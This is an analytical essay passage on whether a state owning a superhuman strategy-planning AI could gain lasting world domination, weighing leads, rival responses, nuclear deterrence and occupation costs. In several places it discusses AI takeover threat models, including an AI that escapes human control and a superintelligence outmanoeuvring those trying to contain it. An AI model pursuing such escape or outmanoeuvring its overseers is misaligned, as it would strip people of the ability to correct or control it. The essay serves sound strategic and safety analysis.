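If Arvel has found a way to turn ordinary resources into domination, perhaps Brenn could do the same, since it has the same resources. This resembles the strategy-stealing argument in Hex, which proves that the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if going second, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show which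 moves the first player should make.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano applies the idea to a world in which an AI with hostile goals controls 1% of all resources and people control 99%. He cites Jessica Taylor's argument that people could be treated as 99 groups. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people would keep about 99% of the influence.

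The symmetry fails if one of the hundred players can see strategies that the others can't. Brenn has the ships to carry out Arvel's best strategy, but it may not have the planner to find it. Watching Arvel might not help much. If Arvel signs a fishing treaty in week 3 to prepare for a move in week 15, Brenn can sign a treaty too without knowing what it is for.

Copying also fails against a strategy that eliminates the copier. If Arvel sinks Brenn's fleet in port, Brenn learns the strategy only after losing the ships it would need to copy it. Defenders of the assumption reply that it means only that an equally good strategy was available to Brenn from the start, such as striking first or keeping its ships at sea, not that Brenn would wait and imitate. That is true, but Brenn's staff still have to think of such a strategy in time. The assumption is more reassuring in a long contest for influence,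 where a player who falls behind can watch and adjust, than in a contest that one attack can decide.

### Opponents with ordinary AI

Brenn's staff could use AI tools too. Barak and Edelman make a similar point about a struggle between people and an AI that has escaped their control. They argue that the AI would face people who have all the other AI tools of the time. They distinguish AI that pursues its own long-term strategy from AI that does short tasks whose results people can judge at once, such as writing software or designing a bridge. They then imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage.

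Brenn could use short-term AI to translate intercepted messages, look for holes in its computer networks, forecast the next month and criticise its draft plans. Much of a planner's value in the 26-week crisis came from making better decisions every two weeks. Public AI forecasters already do about as well as very good human ones over such periods, so Brenn could get part of that benefit without an equal planner. Barak and Edelman add that checking a solution is often easier than finding it, so if a spy brings home one of Arvel's plans, Brenn's staff might understand it even though they could never have devised it.

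Chess provides some evidence for the other side. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. If crises went the same way, Brenn's staff with a weaker program would be only as good as that program. A reader of the essay also objects that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, so it isn't enough to show that most long-term strategies gain little. This objection is fair for a single takeover attempt, but it helps Arvel less, because Arvel needs a winning strategy in one contest after another.

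### Getting the facts about rivals

The planner needs current information about where Brenn's ships are, how much fuel they have and what Brenn's cabinet said last night. Owning the planner doesn't give Arvel access to these secrets. If Brenn suspects that a machine is studying its habits, it can change them, send orders by courier, randomise its decisions or give the machine false information.

A small calculation shows how much harm a lie can do. In the week-25 choice, the blockade brings Arvel +8 if Brenn's leaders are nervous and −2 if they are steady, while talks bring +1. Arvel thinks there is a 20% chance that the leaders are nervous. Then a source in Brenn's foreign ministry, who is right 80% of the time, reports that they are nervous. The report raises Arvel's estimate to 50%, so the blockade is worth +3 on average and the planner recommends it.

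Suppose there is an even chance that Brenn has turned the source and makes him report nervousness whatever the truth. The same report then raises the chance to only 27%, and the blockade is worth about +0.7, which is less than talks are worth. If Arvel doesn't suspect the source, it will declare the blockade anyway, and if the leaders are steady, it will finish on −2. More lookahead wouldn't help, because the error is in what the planner was told. A good planner could compare the source with other reports and might catch the lie, but Brenn can try to corrupt those too.

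### How soon rivals would notice

Dubarle saw in 1948 that a skilled player could exploit the others only if they were ignorant enough. Arvel's success would make other governments less ignorant. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that Arvel has a secret planner, and expect it to win 90% of crises with one and half without. After five wins in a row, they should put the chance of a planner at about 50%. Arvel could lose some minor disputes on purpose to look ordinary, but each loss would slow its campaign.

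Five crises of 26 weeks each take two and a half years, so a run of wins would be a slow warning that one side has a planner. Other signs may come sooner. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and it let selected partners use the model before the public could. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release. Even someone who had missed the announcement could have seen that jump. Building a planner might leave traces too, such as large orders of computer chips or well-known researchers who stop publishing.

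### What rivals would do about it

Rivals who notice don't need to overtake Arvel, because staying close may be enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They think the size of the gap between actors may matter more than who reaches some level of capability first. An actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. People who want their country to race for AGI often assume instead that the first to reach some level can dominate everyone below it.

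They call it an open question whether anyone could gain such a lead. They cite one sceptical argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader has to work harder for each step than the followers do. Followers can also train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. On the other hand, an AI that found much better algorithms might use them to build a still better AI, and so pull ahead quickly. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such fast progress would also make the owner more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no government would have the advantage.

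**Theft** is the cheapest response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security, on which only the highest level can withstand the top-priority operations of a well-resourced state. People generally place AI companies at level two or three, and moving up to four or five would take longer than a few months. Kokotajlo says security experts at the major companies have told him much the same. According to the summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, they say the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated their companies already. These experts are unnamed and the report is second-hand. A thief would have to know how to run and improve the planner, which could take a while if it is unusual. Even so, a single theft could end a lead that took Arvel years to build.

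**Alliance** takes longer to arrange, but it requires no skill with AI. Three states that each match Arvel's arms would together have three times as many, and they could share intelligence about its methods. Kokotajlo expected two or three blocs of nearly equal strength rather than a union of everyone against the leader. Such blocs would still deny Arvel world domination. Wu argues that resisting usually takes less time than dominating, since the weaker side only has to build whatever blocks the attack.

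**Sabotage** is the most dangerous response. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states would not let a rival build an AI that could dominate them. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary of the argument, rivals would disable the project with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. If every state expects this, none will try to build such an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutually assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

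Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in the idea but doubt that it would be stable. As algorithms and chips improve, a dangerous project may no longer need a large data centre that an enemy can find. If projects become good at resisting sabotage and cyberattacks, missiles are the only threat left, and leaders could then start a war over a data centre they had misidentified. The arrangement also works only if every important government believes in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite further criticism by Abecassis, by Rehman and colleagues, and by Wildeford and Delaney.

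A planner may be harder for a rival to find and attack than AGI. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, cost a few thousand dollars to train, and no spy satellite could have spotted the work. But if Arvel can build its planner that cheaply, Brenn can probably build one too. A planner that needs a giant data centre would be harder for Brenn to match, but much easier for it to find and attack. Arvel's best hope of being the only side with a planner is to build one that relies on an idea nobody else has had, which would be easy to hide and hard to copy until the idea leaked.

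Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters of racing tend to suggest, and certainly not inevitable. They represent this in a table of made-up payoffs by lowering the value of being the only one to race from 4 to 3. Holding back is also worth 3 if the rival holds back, so they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0, so racing is never worse in the table and sometimes better. Their case against racing therefore depends on a further argument, that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Their doubts about whether anyone could get far enough ahead do not depend on the table.

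### The check

The lead has to be longer than the time needed to test the planner and to fight the crisis and every later one in the campaign. Anyone making the claim should give both lengths of time. They should also say which AI tools the opponents already have, how Arvel would keep getting reliable information about them, and what would happen if they learned of the planner halfway through.

A short contest can pass this check. Arvel might win an auction or a three-week stand-off before anyone else has an equal planner, especially if the other side makes little use of AI. The 26-week crisis is borderline because a four-month lead is too short for it, while a ten-month lead is long enough if nobody steals the planner in the meantime.

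On present evidence, one side would not remain the planner's only owner long enough to complete a campaign for world domination. Such a campaign would take years, while the measured leads last from weeks to about a year, and each victory would give the remaining rivals another reason to steal the planner, unite or attack. A secret lead could be longer than the public figures, so the evidence can't rule out an exception. But a claim that relies on a secret lead needs a reason to think the lead would last for years.

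The company at the top of a ranking may have the best model in the world, but its rivals often have one that was the best a few months ago. People often make the mistake of treating the leader as the only company with a capable model.

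## Checking whether a winning plan would give control

The sixth premise is that Arvel can turn its victories into lasting control. Suppose Arvel has the only planner and wins the strait. Brenn still has its army, factories and allies, and now wants revenge. Arvel needs someone to carry out the planner's moves, and some way to keep Brenn beaten while Arvel turns to the next opponent.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

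Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from using it. An actor that uses it to take charge of the world forms a singleton, which KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom's book defines as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Winning control of even ten straits would fall far short of giving an actor that much power.

Bostrom lists six superpowers: strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and intelligence amplification. He thinks an AI that can amplify its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five. The planner in the claim can only strategize, so its owner has to find weapons, money and allies elsewhere.

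Christiano, in a guest section of KatjaGrace's post, doubts that a small group could take over the world even with a technological lead, because new technologies usually spread through the world, or at most stay within one country or coalition during a war. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. In the comments, he adds that a 1,000-fold improvement would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Another commenter objects that a project needn't outproduce the world if it controls the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. That is true, but a planner would first have to get control of those armies.

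### Advantage without self-improvement

The planner in the claim doesn't redesign itself, and a few writers have asked whether such an AI could still gain a decisive advantage. Turchin summarises a 2017 essay by Alex Mennen that describes two ways it could. AIs might be better at taking over the world than at programming AIs, or an AI that could build a more capable successor might not do so because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. Turchin's conditions also include an advantage over other AIs and other states as well as over unaided humans.

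Only the first possibility matters for Arvel. Current language models show little sign of it, since they are much better at writing software than at playing long strategy games such as Civilization.

According to the AI researcher Kaj Sotala, a decisive advantage requires an AI to have some offensive capability that exceeds humanity's defensive capabilities. According to Turchin, Sotala links a decisive advantage to superintelligence and expects narrow AI to bring only a major advantage. Turchin warns that a smaller advantage is riskier to use and could make the process more violent.

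A moderately good planner could bring Arvel a series of wars where an overwhelming one would have brought surrenders. Suppose Arvel demands that Brenn submit. For Brenn, submitting scores −10, losing a war scores −15 and winning one scores +5, so it does better to fight if its chance of winning is above 25%. If Arvel would win 95% of such wars, Brenn's chance is 5% and it submits. If Arvel would win 70%, Brenn's chance is 30% and it fights.

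### The other routes on Turchin's list

Turchin discusses strategic dominance, the board-game route, as one way to win a nuclear war or to make an enemy give in because it expects to lose one. He also lists informational dominance (learning the enemy's secrets while keeping one's own), dominance in manufacturing (making better and cheaper weapons in larger numbers), cyberweapons, and small actions with large consequences, such as blackmailing leaders. He gives no probabilities, but strategic dominance is the only one of these he calls less likely. He expects the small actions to work mainly in combination with strategic dominance. He thinks a real decisive advantage would require combining several routes and might last no more than a year.

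The arms shipment example with uneven stakes (+3 for a catch in the north, +1 for a catch in the south, −1 for a miss) shows how these routes differ.

| What Arvel has | Average score against Brenn's best play |
|---|---|
| One patrol, always in the south | −1 |
| One patrol and a planner that finds the best odds | +1/3 |
| One patrol and advance knowledge of every route | +1 |
| Two patrols, one in each channel | +1 |

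The planner is well worth having because it keeps Arvel from making a predictable mistake. But Brenn can hold it to 1/3 however good its plans are. A spy or a second ship raises that limit, and Arvel can use either without a planner.

Turchin puts most of his hope in information. His main historical example is the bombe, the electromechanical machine that helped the Allies break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The decrypted messages mattered because the Allies had ships and aircraft they could use to act on them.

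### Planning multiplies what the owner already has

Turchin expects that if anyone gains a decisive advantage from narrow AI, it will be the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower. He argues that such a service could achieve far more with the same AI than civilians could.

In a toy example from an online discussion, many companies could build a mediocre AI that is good only at nuclear strategy. The AI is worth 1,000 Elo points in a contest between nuclear superpowers. A company that builds it gets no military advantage because the company has no arsenal. The first superpower to get it has a temporary decisive advantage, but even in the example it is unlikely to risk a first strike.

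Suppose a planner raises the share of a navy's ships that are in the right place at the right time from 50% to 80%. A navy of ten ships would then have eight in place instead of five, which is still far fewer than the 50 that a navy of 100 has without a planner. Even perfect planning could only double the number in place, so in this example no planner could make up for a rival with more than twice as many ships. Nobody knows where the limit lies in real conflicts, and it surely varies.

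This is also why the phrase "strategically superhuman" can mislead. Because benwr's definition includes the resources to act, the label could fit a program run by a defence ministry but not the same program on a laptop. In a sealed simulation, the program would have no strategic power. Position also matters, because a planner good enough to hold a strait may not be good enough to capture one. The label therefore describes a planner together with its owner, so you can't tell whether it applies by testing the program alone.

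The best historical argument on the other side comes from the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. One commenter under KatjaGrace's post points out that a few hundred men with superior technology twice defeated millions. Others reply that the Spaniards killed or captured the opposing leaders, carried diseases they were immune to, and gained large numbers of local allies, who wrongly expected to keep a favoured position afterwards. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could find such allies too.

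He is right that a planner's owner needn't start with all the force it will use. If Brenn has rebellious provinces, the planner might find them and suggest what to offer them. But the Spaniards began with weapons and immunities that their opponents lacked, whereas Arvel begins with the same arms as Brenn. Arvel would also have to persuade the rebels, and Cicero, the Diplomacy program, was much better at tactics than at persuasion.

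### What the loser can still do

Unlike a checkmated chess player, a state that has lost a crisis, or even a war, may still be able to destroy its opponent's cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of an all-out war with China, which the United States might ultimately win, but it isn't willing to risk losing a major city. Deterrence works even on an attacker who expects to win, so becoming more likely to win doesn't remove it.

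Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It must produce a very rapid or sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. It must also undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. Outplaying Brenn over the strait does nothing to meet the second condition.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much retaliation matters. Let π be the chance that a first strike leaves the enemy unable to retaliate, *D* the damage if the enemy does retaliate, and *I* the cost of the attempt. The strike breaks even when the prize is worth

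*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 1, the prize has to be worth at least this much:

| Chance of preventing retaliation | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,002 |
| 95% | 54 |
| 99% | 11 |
| 99.9% | 2 |

If Arvel values the strait at 10, even a 99% chance isn't good enough. A planner could help by choosing a better moment, but π depends mostly on weapons, sensors and defences.

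In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale breaks deterrence into three assumptions. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, their forces must still be able to carry it out, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. A decisive advantage has to make at least one of these false. A planner might judge the first better than a human staff would, for instance by working out that Brenn's leaders would never give the order. But if Arvel attacked on that judgement and it was wrong, Arvel would lose its cities.

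The security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, they argue that a 95% effective first strike would still leave a large nuclear power able to do unacceptable damage. Suppose Brenn has 200 weapons and Arvel has an independent 95% chance of destroying each. On average, ten would survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 200, Arvel would need about a 99.95% chance against each one. In a real strike the chances wouldn't be independent, because one flaw in the plan could save many weapons at once.

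Rivals can also adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that the Golden Dome missile shield would take three years even by the American government's optimistic estimate. An opponent could use that time to build more warheads or find other ways to retaliate. Brenn would be able to respond to what it sees, which is the advantage Arvel hoped to get by waiting.

Deterrence has gaps, however, because it protects states that can retaliate, and mainly over things they would risk destruction for. Brenn probably wouldn't start a nuclear war over a fishing treaty, so Arvel's planner could look for gains each too small to provoke one. It could also win much more freely against states without nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues call something like this "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries without disturbing nuclear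 deterrence. They contrast it with a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at one state's mercy. Subnuclear dominance would be an enormous gain for Arvel, but the other nuclear powers would remain independent.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. For those four years, only the Americans had a weapon that could destroy a city, but they didn't use it to take control of the world. Even without a bomb, the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and turned down the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under an international body. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post says the Soviets refused because other countries could have outvoted the communist ones.

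According to Pimpale, several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for using the lead to fight a preventive war, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, when the United States was still far ahead, rejected such a war because of the number of deaths he expected. "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," he said. Winter-Levy and Lalwani likewise attribute American restraint to ethical and political limits.

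The US monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, several times longer than any lead in Epoch AI's rankings, and it was a lead in weapons. It didn't give the US control, so a few months with better plans and ordinary weapons probably wouldn't give an AI's owner control either.

But the United States never tried to conquer the Soviet Union, so we can't conclude from this case that an attempt would have failed. The United States had few bombs in the early years, and a more ruthless government might have used them. Another commenter suggests, following Bostrom, that a state offered an even chance of world domination or destruction would probably refuse, while an AI that isn't averse to risk might accept. Under the claim, a human government would make that choice, so 1945 to 1949 is a reasonable comparison, but it is only one case.

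### Would Arvel know?

An advantage may be decisive without its owner realising it. Turchin gives the example of the American atomic monopoly, during which the Soviet Union made vague claims in 1947 that the atomic secret was no longer secret. This left others unsure how far the Soviet programme had got. Turchin concludes that a state would need very intrusive surveillance of its rivals before it could be sure of its advantage. The Allied code-breakers, by contrast, could infer that the Axis had nothing like their machine, because it would otherwise have switched to harder codes.

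AI makes this uncertainty worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two states could therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

Arvel's own record wouldn't settle the question either. A planner that loses a quarter of its crises would still win ten in a row about 6% of the time. To rule out a 1% chance of losing with the usual 95% confidence, Arvel would need about 300 straight wins, or 150 years of 26-week crises. Those wins still wouldn't test the plan that matters most, a first strike. Rodriguez reports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's point that nobody can try one out on the real target, which makes near-certainty almost impossible.

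Overrating the planner could do as much harm as a real advantage. If Arvel's leaders overrate their planner, they may start a war they can't win. Brenn may overrate it too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that deterrence might weaken if a government merely believes a rival can find its nuclear weapons, since fear of losing them gives it a reason to use them early.

### Would Arvel act, and could it hold on?

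Bostrom separates having an advantage from being willing to use it, but Pimpale includes willingness in his definition. For him, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to keep developing its own technology while stopping all others from developing anything stronger. A weapon that would kill most of humanity might count as an advantage for a terrorist group, but not for a democracy that would never use it.

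A drawback of this definition is that political will can change quickly, so a country could gain or lose a decisive advantage on election day without any change in its forces. The definition is still useful for judging Arvel's planner, whose advice is worthless if the cabinet won't follow it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make a similar point about an American project to build superintelligence and dominate the world. They write that the project could fail if the government won't use the system for fear of abuses of power, or if the necessary measures are too invasive to be politically acceptable.

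Pimpale also separates capabilities that an owner can reveal from those it has to keep secret. A state can show a rival its bombs and get its way by threatening to use them. A planner is harder to use as a threat, because a rival that knows about it can take steps against it. So Arvel may have to keep winning actual contests rather than rely on threats.

After each victory, Arvel has to keep control of the country it defeated. Suppose holding a hostile country takes one soldier for every 50 inhabitants, and Arvel and each of its rivals have 30 million people. Occupying Brenn would take 600,000 soldiers, and occupying five such countries would take three million, a tenth of Arvel's population. A planner could reduce the number by placing soldiers better or finding local partners, but Arvel would still need some soldiers. Barnett and Scher raise the same problem globally, asking how little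 intervention in other countries would keep things stable. Their example is AI surveillance, which Arvel would need in addition to a planner.

### How recent papers divide

Writers disagree about whether even superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three camps. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of such an AI. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without giving anyone the military technology to prevail over all others.

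Planning plays a small part in the dominance doctrine. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, the leader first uses AI to do AI research, which widens its lead. It then uses that lead to develop new weapons, missile defences, cyberattacks, drone swarms and automated factories. The winner has equipment that its rivals can't match, an advantage Arvel lacks because its equipment is the same as Brenn's.

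Superior planning appears mainly in the argument about loss of control. In that argument, a superintelligent AI outmanoeuvres the people trying to contain it because it is far better at strategic planning and execution. Many believers in dominance accept this too, but expect engineers to find a way to control the AI in time. The argument offers limited support for Arvel's planner, because the AI it describes also acts on its plans. Arvel's planner advises a government, which has to carry out the advice with ordinary ships and officials.

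Other papers disagree about deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first state with a controlled general AI will dominate completely and that its rivals can't strike back, so it isn't evidence that this would happen. Pimpale's follow-up, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. Barnett and Scher leave the question open and list a failure to break nuclear deterrence among the ways a national project could go wrong.

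Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. They also cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The dispute is unsettled, and the evidence on both sides is mostly argument and historical comparison. But both sides are arguing about what AI could build, find or disable. A planner that did none of these things would leave Brenn's ability to retaliate almost intact, even if those who expect dominance were right about superintelligence.

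### The check

Anyone checking whether a winning plan would give control should identify the forces, money or access that would carry it out, counting only what the owner already has or could realistically get. They should also consider, from the loser's point of view, what it could still do afterwards, including retaliating, trying later to win back what it lost, and getting help from others.

A plan passes the strong test if its owner has the means for every step, the loser can neither retaliate nor recover, and the owner knows this and is willing to act. It passes a weaker test if it wins something limited that the owner can keep with acceptable losses. If Brenn had no nuclear weapons, a plan for Arvel to take the strait and leave the rest of the country alone might pass the weaker test.

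The premise fails if the plan needs forces that the owner doesn't have, if the loser can still do unbearable damage, or if holding the gains uses up resources needed for the next contest. In a nuclear-armed world, a planner doesn't satisfy the strong form unless something else prevents retaliation. Most of the advantage would then come from whatever prevented it, such as a near-perfect missile defence.

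After a conflict between states, the loser can still act. People who reason from chess tend to overlook this because a chess game ends with the winning move.
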